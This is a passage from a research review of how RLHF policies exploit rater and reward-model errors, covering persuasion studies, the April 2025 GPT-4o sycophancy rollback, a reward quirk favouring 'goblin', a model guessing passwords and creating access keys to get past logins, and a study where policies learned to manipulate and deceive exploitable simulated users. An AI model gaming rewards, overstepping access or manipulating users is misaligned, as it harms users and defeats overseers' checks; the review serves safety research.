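Hiding the rater's identity from the policy would not discourage it from exploiting weaknesses that raters share. In the experiment, the work that both supervisors valued was mostly useful, as the colleagues' ratings and the bonuses confirm. But if every rater trusts a confident tone, training rewards that tone just as much when the rater is unknown. Ordinary RLHF already hides the annotator's identity, so developers have probably gained most of this benefit. They could gain more where a policy can identify its rater, as when users rate their own conversations after stating their opinions.

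Random selection also has a drawback when some raters are better than others. De Janvry and colleagues warn that hiding the evaluator's identity might not help if one supervisor judges work more accurately and the organization can commit to using that person. For a medical question, a doctor may be a better rater than a random member of the public, even if the policy can predict that the doctor will be the rater.

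Hiding the evaluator's identity has no effect when there is only one reward model, because the policy gets a score for every answer and training reinforces whatever scores well. The employees, by contrast, had to decide how to spend most of a year before anyone evaluated them. Adding random noise to the scores would not recreate their uncertainty. It would slow training, but the noise would average out over many answers and leave the reward model's errors in place.

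A developer could train several reward models and choose one at random to score each answer. On average, this pushes the policy in the same direction as training on the mean of their scores. It therefore works like an ensemble and has the same weakness, which is that the models can share errors.

### Predictions by evaluator

The table matches each kind of evaluator with the economic model whose assumptions fit it best. The table groups language-model judges that have fixed weights with the fixed rules, because these judges do not learn from being misled, even though arguments can change their verdicts.

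| Evaluator | Correction for influence | Closest economic model | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | None | Multitasking and distorted measures | The score rises faster than quality, and the gap grows until training stops |
| Frozen language-model judge | None, unless its instructions help it detect influence | Distorted measures | The same widening gap, partly through plausible arguments |
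| Reward model retrained on new comparisons | Only for tricks that raters notice | Distorted measures, revised at intervals | Model error shrinks after retraining, but rater error returns |
| Annotators who get no feedback | Little | Signal jamming with an evaluator who expects no influence | Approval rises even when correctness does not |
| Experienced users | Partial, for mistakes they discover | Signal jamming with an evaluator who expects influence | Users trust answers less in general, but persuasive answers still win comparisons |
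| People rating answers to their own prompts | Little, if they have only their own opinion to judge by | Yes-men | The policy agrees with opinions in the prompt, mainly where nobody can check the answer |
| Raters drawn at random from a varied group | Depends on the raters | Influence activities with a hidden evaluator | The policy caters less to individual tastes but exploits shared weaknesses as before |
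| Raters who know how the policy behaves | Full, on average | Bayesian persuasion | Raters approve some wrong answers but do no worse than if they ignored the answers |

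## Which findings on persuasion carry over

Economic models describe what an evaluator can infer from the work they see. Psychologists have measured what changes people's minds, including compliments and confident delivery that carry no information about the work. A reward model can reproduce some of these reactions, but only when something in the prompt or the answer triggers them.

### Arguments and surface cues

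The elaboration likelihood model of the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people change their minds because they have thought about the arguments. On the peripheral route, they rely on a cue instead, such as the speaker's credentials. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) treat the amount of thought as a continuous scale. How much people think depends on their motivation, which is higher, for instance, when the issue affects them, and on their ability, which distraction or a lack of knowledge reduces. When either falls, cues have more influence.

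In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) played 145 students a recording in favour of a compulsory exam before graduation. Half heard that the exam might start the following year, and half that it would start in ten years, long after they had left. The recording gave either strong arguments, such as statistics from other universities, or weak ones, such as the story of a friend who took the exam and now had a prestigious job. The students also heard that the proposal came from either a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school.

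The quality of the arguments mattered more to students whom the exam would affect, while the source's expertise made a significant difference only to the others. Both differences between the groups were small. The published statistics imply that they account for about 4% and 3% of the variation in attitudes that the other factors left unexplained.

Chaiken (1980) found a similar pattern with likability. When people had little at stake, one argument from a likable speaker persuaded them more than five from an unlikable one. But the number of arguments can also serve as a cue, as Petty and colleagues point out, because people can count arguments without assessing them. A long answer full of claims may therefore impress a rater who checks none of them.

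The evidence for the central route also has a weakness. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports that the "strong" arguments in these experiments differed from the weak ones in both strength and valence, which its own experiment separated. Roughly, strength is how well an argument supports its claim, and valence is whether it promises a welcome result. If careful readers respond partly to valence, more thought will not fully protect a rater from being swayed by an answer that promises a welcome result.

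An annotator who judges a stranger's question for a fixed fee has little at stake and may know little about the subject. Petty and Cacioppo's model therefore predicts that tone, length and apparent expertise will sway annotators more than users who have to act on the answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of datasets gives this only mixed support. The preference for agreeable answers was weaker for high-stakes claims in HH-RLHF but stronger for them in Chatbot Arena. The model could explain the Chatbot Arena result, because it allows that people who care about an issue may think hard to defend what they already believe, but this flexibility also makes it difficult to refute.

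### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested one cue, a confident tone, using language models much weaker than today's. They had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain, or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

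| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. They reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in the authoritative ones. The true error rates are uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so 24.6% represents no more than 15 answers. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. Neither the small sample nor the difference in length explains why the crowdworkers missed a much larger share of the errors in the authoritative answers.

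A reward model trained on these error reports would treat confidence as a sign of accuracy. Raters' judgments of overall quality also correlated with how assertive an answer seemed (0.68), though this may be partly because good answers sound more assured. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

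The crowdworkers could look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and were instructed to do so. But they earned 60 pence for checking two answers for seven kinds of error, and their median pay of more than £13 an hour implies that they spent less than three minutes on a typical pair.

Crowdworkers also tended to let their judgement of one quality affect their judgement of another. When the researchers showed them an answer to a different question, they marked it down for factual accuracy as well as relevance, although an irrelevant answer can be true. People asked to look for errors first gave overall scores that tracked the errors more closely than the scores of a separate group who judged only overall quality. Some of that closer match may reflect a wish to be consistent with the errors they had just reported, and those reports were already biased towards confident answers.

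These results cannot separate the effect of time from that of expertise, because the researchers differed from the crowdworkers in knowledge, effort and interest in the result. Wen and colleagues' study does not separate the two either, because all its evaluators had the same time limit on a given task. A study could separate them by randomly assigning time limits to both experts and non-experts. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that extra time will help experts more than people who do not know what to check, because careful evaluation requires ability as well as motivation.

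### Noticing an attempt to persuade

People also have beliefs about persuasion itself. The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright based their 1994 persuasion knowledge model on these beliefs. Over the years, people learn how advertisers and salespeople work. Once a customer recognizes a compliment as a sales technique, its meaning changes for them. Customers often then resist, though in the model they may also decide to go along.

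A social psychology textbook from Macmillan reports that people found arguments less convincing when they knew in advance that someone wanted to change their mind about an issue they cared about (Petty and Cacioppo, 1979). The textbook adds that listeners trust a speaker more when they do not realize that the message is aimed at them. A chatbot's reply to a question looks like help, so it gives raters little reason to be on guard.

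A warning improves the training data only if it makes raters examine answers more closely, because general suspicion doesn't change how they rank the answers. Petty and Cacioppo list warnings among the factors that affect both how closely people examine a message and whether they lean for or against it, so a warning could make raters more careful or just more suspicious.

In either case, raters can penalize only the tactics they recognize. A reward model trained on their choices will give obvious flattery a low score but won't penalize subtler influence, so the policy should shift toward subtler influence. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky model made a similar shift, but it was trained against verifiers that could learn to catch tricks people had not noticed.

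### Agreeing with the person who decides

Ingratiation means making oneself likable to get something, for example by flattering a superior or adopting their opinions. *Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012) studied the adopting of opinions in a laboratory. Three workers performed a task, and a manager decided which of them would receive the highest payment. Everyone had also given an opinion on four topics in artistic taste and public policy, all unrelated to the task.

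In one version, the manager saw the workers' original opinions. In another, the workers learned the manager's opinion first and could change their own before the manager saw it, and most did. In a third version, a random draw decided the payments, so agreeing with the manager could not raise a worker's pay. Some workers still conformed, but the difference between the second and third versions showed that most of the conformity in the second was strategic. Workers who had performed less well conformed more.

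Most managers rewarded the best performer, but they also favoured workers who shared their views. This looks more like a simple preference for similar people than the yes-man's problem, in which agreement is evidence of effort, because the opinions contained no information about the work. The preference weakened when managers knew that workers could have changed their answers, as the persuasion knowledge model predicts, but it did not disappear.

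Robin and colleagues then tried three remedies. Making workers pay to change their opinions discouraged ingratiation. Paying managers according to the workers' output led them to give performance more weight in their decisions. Measuring performance more precisely had a similar but slightly smaller effect. Managers paid by output still favoured workers who agreed with them, and the workers kept conforming as much as before.

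This implies that accuracy bonuses and easily checked answers will reduce how much annotators reward agreement, but won't eliminate it. It also implies that agreeing with the user can help an answer even when the user's opinion is irrelevant to the request. Someone who mentions their politics while asking for a recipe might give a slightly higher rating to a reply that expresses the same views.

The size of the effect outside the laboratory is harder to establish. De Janvry and colleagues' field experiment is a poor guide to annotation because its employees had most of a year to win over one supervisor, partly through useful work. A rater comparing two anonymous answers has no such relationship with their source.

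### What the text can carry

A reward model learns the average choice that people made between answers like the ones in front of it. Suppose hurried raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one 80% of the time, and careful raters do so 20% of the time. If 70% of the comparisons come from hurried raters, the confident answer wins

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%

of them, and the reward model scores it about half a point higher. If only 30% come from hurried raters, it wins 38% and scores half a point lower. The reward model never sees which raters were in a hurry. It applies the same average to every later answer, including answers that a careful person will read.

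Some variation in raters' attention does can be predicted from the text. Raters may rely on tone mainly when a question is difficult, and the reward model receives the question as input. In the same example, if 30% of raters rely on tone for easy questions and 70% for hard ones, the reward model can learn to penalize confident errors on easy questions and reward them on hard ones. The policy would then learn to sound most confident on the questions people are least able to check. Consistent with this, Sharma and colleagues found that both crowdworkers and a reward model favoured explained corrections less reliably when the misconceptions were harder.

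Other reactions depend on facts outside the text. In a study by Robin and colleagues, managers gave the same opinion less credit when they knew the worker could have faked it. A reward model trained on a mixture of both situations would get identical text in each and learn to give it an intermediate amount of credit. A developer can warn a language-model judge about manipulation in its instructions, but an ordinary reward model has no equivalent setting.

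For the same reason, a reward model doesn't reproduce reactions that build up over time. Someone who receives a favour may feel obliged to return it later, and a customer who hears the same compliment every day may start to doubt it. A reward model can learn that people like a reply that mentions how much effort went into it, but it doesn't accumulate any obligation to the policy, and it gives the thousandth such reply the same score as the first. If people would have tired of the phrase by then, the training reward overstates its appeal, and the excess is model error.

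### Tired and distressed raters

A frozen reward model does not get tired or upset, but it can still reflect the fatigue or distress of the people who labelled its data. If the raters' states vary at random, the effects mostly cancel out. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider the case where a shared strain pushes many raters' choices in the same direction. They offer this as a hypothesis and propose a way to audit for it, but they do not measure the effect, and the numbers in their calculations are illustrative.

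Let p be the probability that raters in a normal state prefer answer A, f the share of comparisons made under strain, and δ the change that strain causes. The data will then show

observed preference for A = p + f·δ

If a fifth of the comparisons come from strained raters, and strain makes a rater 15 percentage points more likely to choose A, an even split becomes 53 to 47 in A's favor. The reward model then scores A 0.12 points higher. In the optimal policy with a KL penalty of strength β, that gap multiplies A's odds by exp(0.12/β). The factor is 1.4 for β = 1/3 and about 400 for InstructGPT's β of 0.02, though real training stops well short of that optimum.

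More raters from the same workplace would not dilute the shift. They would also add less information than their number implies, because their judgements are correlated. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they estimate the average preference about as precisely as 48 independent raters. The correlation does not change the size of the shift, but it makes agreement a poor check on quality, since raters under the same strain may agree with one another. Testing the reward model on more comparisons from those raters would not reveal the shift either.

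Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters under prolonged strain will favour replies that offer immediate comfort, validate unconditionally and delay practical advice. If so, models trained on these raters' choices should write this way mainly when users describe grief, loneliness or trauma, and hardly at all when users ask for facts. General training towards a friendly tone would add warmth more evenly across these conversations.

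Their proposed pilot study would collect answers to 200 prompts from three training stages of Tulu 3, an open language model with eight billion parameters. It would test whether their measures of comforting language are reliable. It could not show that raters' distress had caused any difference it found, because a company may deliberately train a model to be comforting, and other training data could have the same effect. Establishing that cause would require records of what individual raters saw and chose over time, or an experiment comparing their choices under calm and stressful conditions.

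The case for such research rests on reports from related work, such as content moderation and safety labelling, which describe repeated exposure to violent material, heavy workloads and little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is much less evidence about the people who compare chatbot answers. Some of these raters may also do safety labelling, and others may encounter distressing prompts while comparing answers.

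### Images that mislead people

All of these influences work through something a person understands, such as a claim, a tone of voice or a compliment, whereas reward models can also give high scores to gibberish. If meaningless content can trigger errors in people too, adversarial search could mislead raters without persuading them of anything. Researchers have tested this more directly with images than with text.

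In Elsayed and colleagues' experiment with briefly shown pictures, 29 of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs were less accurate on the altered images than on the originals. To check that the alterations did more than degrade the picture, the researchers also flipped each alteration upside down before adding it. The flipped alterations hardly affected the networks, and 22 of the 35 people did worse with the upright alterations than with the flipped ones. When neither available answer was correct, the alterations swayed people's quick responses but had no significant effect on slow ones. People with unlimited time could generally still name the original object.

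Veerabadran and colleagues report an effect size for what appear to be the same data, since the number of participants matches in every group. They then removed the time limit and showed two versions of one picture side by side, each altered towards a different category. People had to say, for example, which version looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed an omelette.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used a different network to design the alterations, one trained on adversarial examples until small changes no longer easily fooled it. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. In the table, Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

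| Experiment | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues, altered images against upside-down alterations | 0.06–0.07 seconds | 4 to 9 percentage points more errors (d = 0.66) |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, cats and dogs | Unlimited | 13.5% errors, up from 8.9% (d = 0.45) |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, pairs with the smallest alterations | Unlimited | 52% chose the predicted picture, where chance is 50% (d ≈ 0.2) |
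| Gaziv and colleagues, alterations towards a chosen animal | 0.2 seconds | 60% named that animal, where chance is 11% |

People are therefore susceptible too, but ordinary networks predict their weaknesses poorly. With the smallest alterations, a network that wasn't used to design them responded as predicted 85.3% of the time, while people did so 52% of the time. Larger alterations raised the human rate by only a few percentage points.

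Sceptics argue that people sometimes agree with a network's label for a picture without seeing it that way themselves. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people can anticipate how a machine will label a strange picture, and *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of the agreement between people and networks to educated guesses from features such as colour. The results with paired pictures partly answer this objection. The alterations were very small, and people chose differently between the same two versions depending on the question, so a general dislike of the more distorted picture cannot explain the result.

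Gaziv and colleagues' results are harder to explain away. When they altered pictures only to disrupt recognition, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. Equally strong alterations from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference, though reading an answer takes much longer than that. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the alterations changed a typical pixel by about 20 brightness levels out of 255. At that strength, a picture of a dog may have gained some real features of a bird, so it is debatable whether people who call it a bird are making a mistake, whereas people who believe a false statement in a chatbot's answer are clearly mistaken.

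People's resistance to ordinary adversarial images thus came partly from the attacker's poor model of human vision. The same could apply to text. Adversarial training, such as Bukharin and colleagues' method, removes reward-model errors that people do not share. The remaining errors that a policy can find may then mislead people more often, as happened with images. Nobody has tested this by comparing how often people accept wrong answers optimized against a reward model with and without such training.

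An attacker could also model one person instead of the average. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes images that lie near a network's boundary between categories and that different people see differently. With limited data on people's choices, the researchers adjusted the network to match these individual differences. A standard reward model pools everyone's comparisons, so it has no individual profile to exploit. Even with a profile, the gain might be small, as it was in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations.

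## How human and model feedback combine in production training

Before a commercial chatbot is released, annotators compare its answers, reward models and language-model judges score far more of them, programs check its code and mathematics, and a small group of users tries the finished product. Each of these evaluators can correct errors that another rewards and add its own, so the balance between model error and rater error depends on how the developer combines their feedback.

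### What developers disclose

In May 2025, OpenAI described how it trains model updates to explain a failed update to GPT-4o. For each update, it first used imitation training, then reinforcement learning with several reward signals. It chose and weighted these signals by considering whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models' behaviour. Staff often tested small training changes separately, then combined them in one candidate model.

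OpenAI then ran automated tests of the candidate's mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experienced model designers also talked to it, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", to catch problems the automated tests might miss. Safety tests could block the launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, a trial with a small share of users.

The documents that accompany 2026 models are often long, but their descriptions of post-training are short. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. Its section on the training process covers post-training in one sentence, about making the model follow Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants it to have. The next section adds that crowdworkers help with "preference selection,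 safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The wording is nearly the same as in Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in the training section of the November card either.

Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could include choices by people, models or both. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form for the EU's AI Act, confirms that OpenAI may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, subject to their privacy settings. Vendors and experienced professionals also create training data. The form covers where training content came from, not how OpenAI scored answers, so it doesn't show whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings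 still serve as a reward.

None of these passages gives the weight of each reward signal or how often the developer retrains its reward models on new comparisons. Developers of open-weight models sometimes publish more. DeepSeek, for example, disclosed which kinds of reward it used at each stage of R1's training.

### What each evaluator corrects

The table lists the main points at which a person or a model can score a production system.

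| Evaluator | Error it can correct | Error it can reward |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators comparing the latest policy's answers | Model error | Rater error |
| Language-model judge applying written rules | Rater error that the rules cover, such as a liking for flattery | The judge's own mistakes, a form of model error |
| Automatic check | Both, if it measures what the developer wants | Model error, if it measures something else |
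| User feedback used as a reward | Mistakes annotators make about what users need | Rater error, including weaknesses of particular users |
| Expert testers | Errors that ordinary raters overlook | The testers' own tastes |
| A/B test before launch | Model error that users notice | Rater error |

New comparisons do not correct rater error, as in the robot hand example. They also provide information only about how two answers differ. Suppose a share q of the policy's answers opens with an empty compliment. The probability that exactly one of two randomly chosen answers has a compliment is 2q(1 − q), which is 50% when half the answers have one and about 2% when 99% do. Once every answer has one, an annotator who dislikes compliments cannot show this by choosing between answers. A developer should therefore collect new labels before a habit becomes universal, or include answers from an older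 model in the comparisons.

A judge that applies written rules can correct raters' mistakes only by disagreeing with them. This disagreement counts as model error, but it cancels the rater error. A developer who measured the judge by its agreement with raters would therefore conclude that a useful rule against flattery had made the judge worse.

### When an automatic check rewards the wrong thing

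Automatic checks involve no rater, so a policy gains nothing from them by sounding confident. They can still fail, as they did when Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1. In part of its training, the model carried out tasks on simulated computers through a graphical interface. In a small share of these tasks, it met a login screen but had no password. The scoring favoured attempts in which the model guessed common credentials such as "admin" and "admin123", or created new access keys to get around the login.

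Anthropic noticed the problem early in the run through manual review. It then tested its models on simulated computers without the fault, and every production Claude model tried to guess credentials in every attempt. Mythos 5.1 went further in about 20% of attempts. An audit found that around half of the computer-use environments either rewarded such exploits or made them possible, and Anthropic removed these environments from future training runs until it could improve them.

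This counts as model error if the rater sees the whole episode, because the people who read the transcripts objected. A rater who saw only the finished task might have approved, as Lang and colleagues' rater approved of a log with the error messages removed. Replacing the automatic check with hurried people who look only at the result would therefore not have solved the problem.

Anthropic says it missed the fault because it had tested the environments with older models that could not find some of the exploits, and because it had not retested old environments after improving its methods. A check can thus look sound until a more capable policy trains against it. Anthropic has since found that weaker models discover more of these exploits when given much more computing time and suitable prompts.

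Successful cheating was rare elsewhere. In a large group of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of training episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. These estimates depend on what a language-model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, classified as cheating.

At the start of reinforcement learning, most of the policy's long coding episodes contained reasoning about a grader that the prompt had not mentioned. The rate stayed fairly constant during training. In environments concerned with alignment, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it was around 5% at the end. Anthropic thinks most of these cases did not involve exploiting the grader, but they show that a production policy can reason about how its work will be scored, which simple selection among answers does not require.

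Models also do much of the reviewing after training. For each model, Anthropic's automated audit runs about 4,100 investigations in which one model probes another's behaviour and a judge scores the results. For Mythos 5.1, the judge was Claude Mythos 5. Experts read hundreds of transcripts as part of the wider assessment. A judge from the same family as the model it assesses may share that model's blind spots and may also favour it. Anthropic tests for such bias and found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. It was the first model to do so since Opus 4.7.

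### Choosing between finished models

A developer can select for human approval even if that approval never influences training. For example, it might train several candidate models entirely on automatic checks and release the one users like best, which applies best-of-n sampling to whole models.

Suppose five candidates differ in true quality and in how much users overrate them. The two vary independently, each with a standard deviation of one point, and the A/B test measures approval exactly. On average, the most popular candidate will exceed the typical candidate by 0.82 points in quality and by 0.82 points in overrating. Testing with more users would not reduce this overrating, because the error lies in what users approve of, not in how precisely the test measures their approval.

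Choosing among five models with an A/B test is mild optimization, and it can only favour a way of pleasing people that one of the candidates already has. But the effect can accumulate if each release starts from the last one. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

An average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose a candidate model encourages the bad ideas of 2% of users and treats everyone else as before. If approval among those users rises from 50% to 95%, overall approval rises by 0.9 percentage points, which appears in the A/B test as a small improvement.

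Other pre-launch tests measure how the model behaves rather than whether people like it. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Such a test can find actions that a satisfied user would miss, provided whoever assigns the flags can recognize those actions.

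### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's failed update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

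A calculation with invented numbers shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the original reward scores a sycophantic answer one point below an honest one, and each of three changes reduces that gap by 0.4 points. The honest answer is still 0.6 points ahead after any one change and 0.2 ahead after any two, but all three together put the sycophantic answer 0.2 points ahead. Testing each change separately would not reveal this reversal. In the optimal policy with β = 0.1, the third change alone multiplies the odds of the sycophantic answer by e⁴, or about 55.

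The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its tests before deployment measured it. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few subjective doubts against good test results. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

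The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), one user told it that they had stopped taking their medication and could hear radio signals through the walls, and the model said it was proud of them for speaking their truth. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

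OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results are good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before deployment, give more weight to expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Three months later, Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes. Georgetown Law also listed open questions, including who had approved the update, how the model had scored on internal tests and what score it had needed for release.

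### Which error the update exploited

The users in the A/B test resemble the fresh raters in the first of the two tests for separating the errors, who judge answers under ordinary conditions, and their approval was high. The expert testers resemble the raters in the second test, who have more time and knowledge, and some of them had doubts. This combination points to rater error, as does OpenAI's early explanation, quoted by Georgetown Law, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

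Part of the error may have come from having users rate one answer at a time with a thumbs up. A single compliment may be pleasant and harmless, but the same user may dislike a chatbot that praises everything, or may come to rely on its praise when making a serious decision. Ratings of single answers don't capture that pattern. The wider release added many more users and a few more days of use, and either could explain why the problem became obvious so quickly.

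The evidence does not rule out reward model error. Users in an A/B test respond to the whole model, so they may have liked its more recent knowledge and tolerated the flattery. Any model that predicted users' ratings during training could have overestimated how much they liked agreement. OpenAI's account does not describe how it turned the thumbs ratings into a reward or how much weight it gave them.

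The system prompt also played a part, so training does not explain everything users saw. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and OpenAI's first remedy was to change the prompt. Rater error remains the best explanation for why the launch went ahead, because the decision relied on the reactions of real people, but it is a weaker explanation for the training failure.

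### A reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a production case in which the reward had a quirk. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. The words appeared in metaphors, and OpenAI was not very concerned at first.

After GPT-5.4 made the habit of mentioning goblins more noticeable, OpenAI traced much of it to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Mentions were about 78 times as common per response with the Nerdy personality as without it. Its system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, but this explained only part of the difference.

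OpenAI then used Codex to compare answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI applied this reward only when training with the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. Some of the model's answers then became examples for later models to imitate. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in these examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

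OpenAI mentions only a "reward signal", which could have come from a reward model trained on human comparisons or from a language-model judge instructed to look for a nerdy style. OpenAI reports no sign that raters had asked for goblins, and it first investigated after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Model error is therefore the more likely explanation.

Raters may still have contributed, because OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be charming. If raters preferred the answer with the creature in side-by-side comparisons, the reward would have reflected their taste correctly, and the mistake would have been to score each answer without considering how often the joke appeared across answers. Showing raters pairs of answers that differ only in the creature word would show whether they had this preference.

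The goblins were much easier to recognize than sycophancy, because anyone can count how often a word appears. But they lasted far longer than the April 2025 update, which OpenAI withdrew within days. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. However, GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and its training data already contained answers shaped by the reward, so Codex needed an instruction to suppress the habit.

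### Simulated users and targeted manipulation

A policy that learns from users' ratings might treat some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with language models simulating all the users and giving all the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The researchers created four kinds of conversation. In the first, a user tells a chatbot therapist about a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. In the second, a user wants to book a ticket but cannot see that the booking tool has failed. In the third, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful. In the fourth, a user asks political questions that reveal their opinion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 different openings for these conversations.

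The policy was Llama 3 8B, which Meta had already trained to be safe. The same model simulated most of the users, and GPT-4o mini supplied the ratings from users who were unsure what to do. After each round, the researchers trained the policy with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a positive or negative rating for each conversation, not pairs of answers.

When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the policy learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political opinions. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

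The researchers then made only some of the therapy users exploitable. The background text implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the policy learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving the other 98% suitable advice. The policy learned this even in a version that did not describe the exploitable users as gullible.

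A small share of exploitable users is enough because the formula for the optimal policy applies to each prompt separately, so it does not depend on the number of similar users. Suppose harmful encouragement receives a reward one point higher than honest advice from an exploitable user and one point lower from anyone else. Encouraging everyone would lower the average reward by 0.96 points. Encouraging only the exploitable 2% would raise the average by just 0.02 points, but would raise the reward on those users' prompts by a full point.

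This strategy requires the policy to recognize exploitable users. If encouragement gains as much reward with them as it loses with other users, it beats honest advice only when the user is more likely than not to be exploitable. When 2% of users are exploitable, that requires a cue in the conversation that is more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. If the cue is only ten times as common, a user who shows it has a 17% chance of being exploitable, and honest advice gets more reward on average. The simulated backgrounds provided clear cues by design. Real conversations may provide weaker ones, although a chatbot that remembers many conversations could combine them.

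### Safeguards that failed in the simulation

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data to the training, but this had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when such data made up as much as 75% of the total. They also had GPT-4o mini veto harmful conversations before the policy could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking task the policy stopped lying about successful bookings and began to talk users out of booking, a subtler tactic that the veto missed. For example, it might question whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

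Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to show that anything was wrong. The policy trained with 2% exploitable users scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety data even improved the scores in some cases without making the therapy conversations safer. A developer who relied on these tests could have released a harmful model that scored better than the original.

When Williams and colleagues let a trained policy reason in writing before answering, its reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and sometimes included plans to deceive the user for their supposed benefit. The researchers warn that such reasoning may not reflect what caused the answer, so it does not prove an intention to manipulate.

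### What simulated users leave unproved

The experiment shows that a model can learn during training to identify and exploit a small group of evaluators who reward harmful answers. It does not measure how common such people are, because the researchers chose the share of exploitable users and wrote the instructions for how they would react. A real person who wants encouragement may still give a thumbs down to a chatbot that recommends drugs, or may give no rating.

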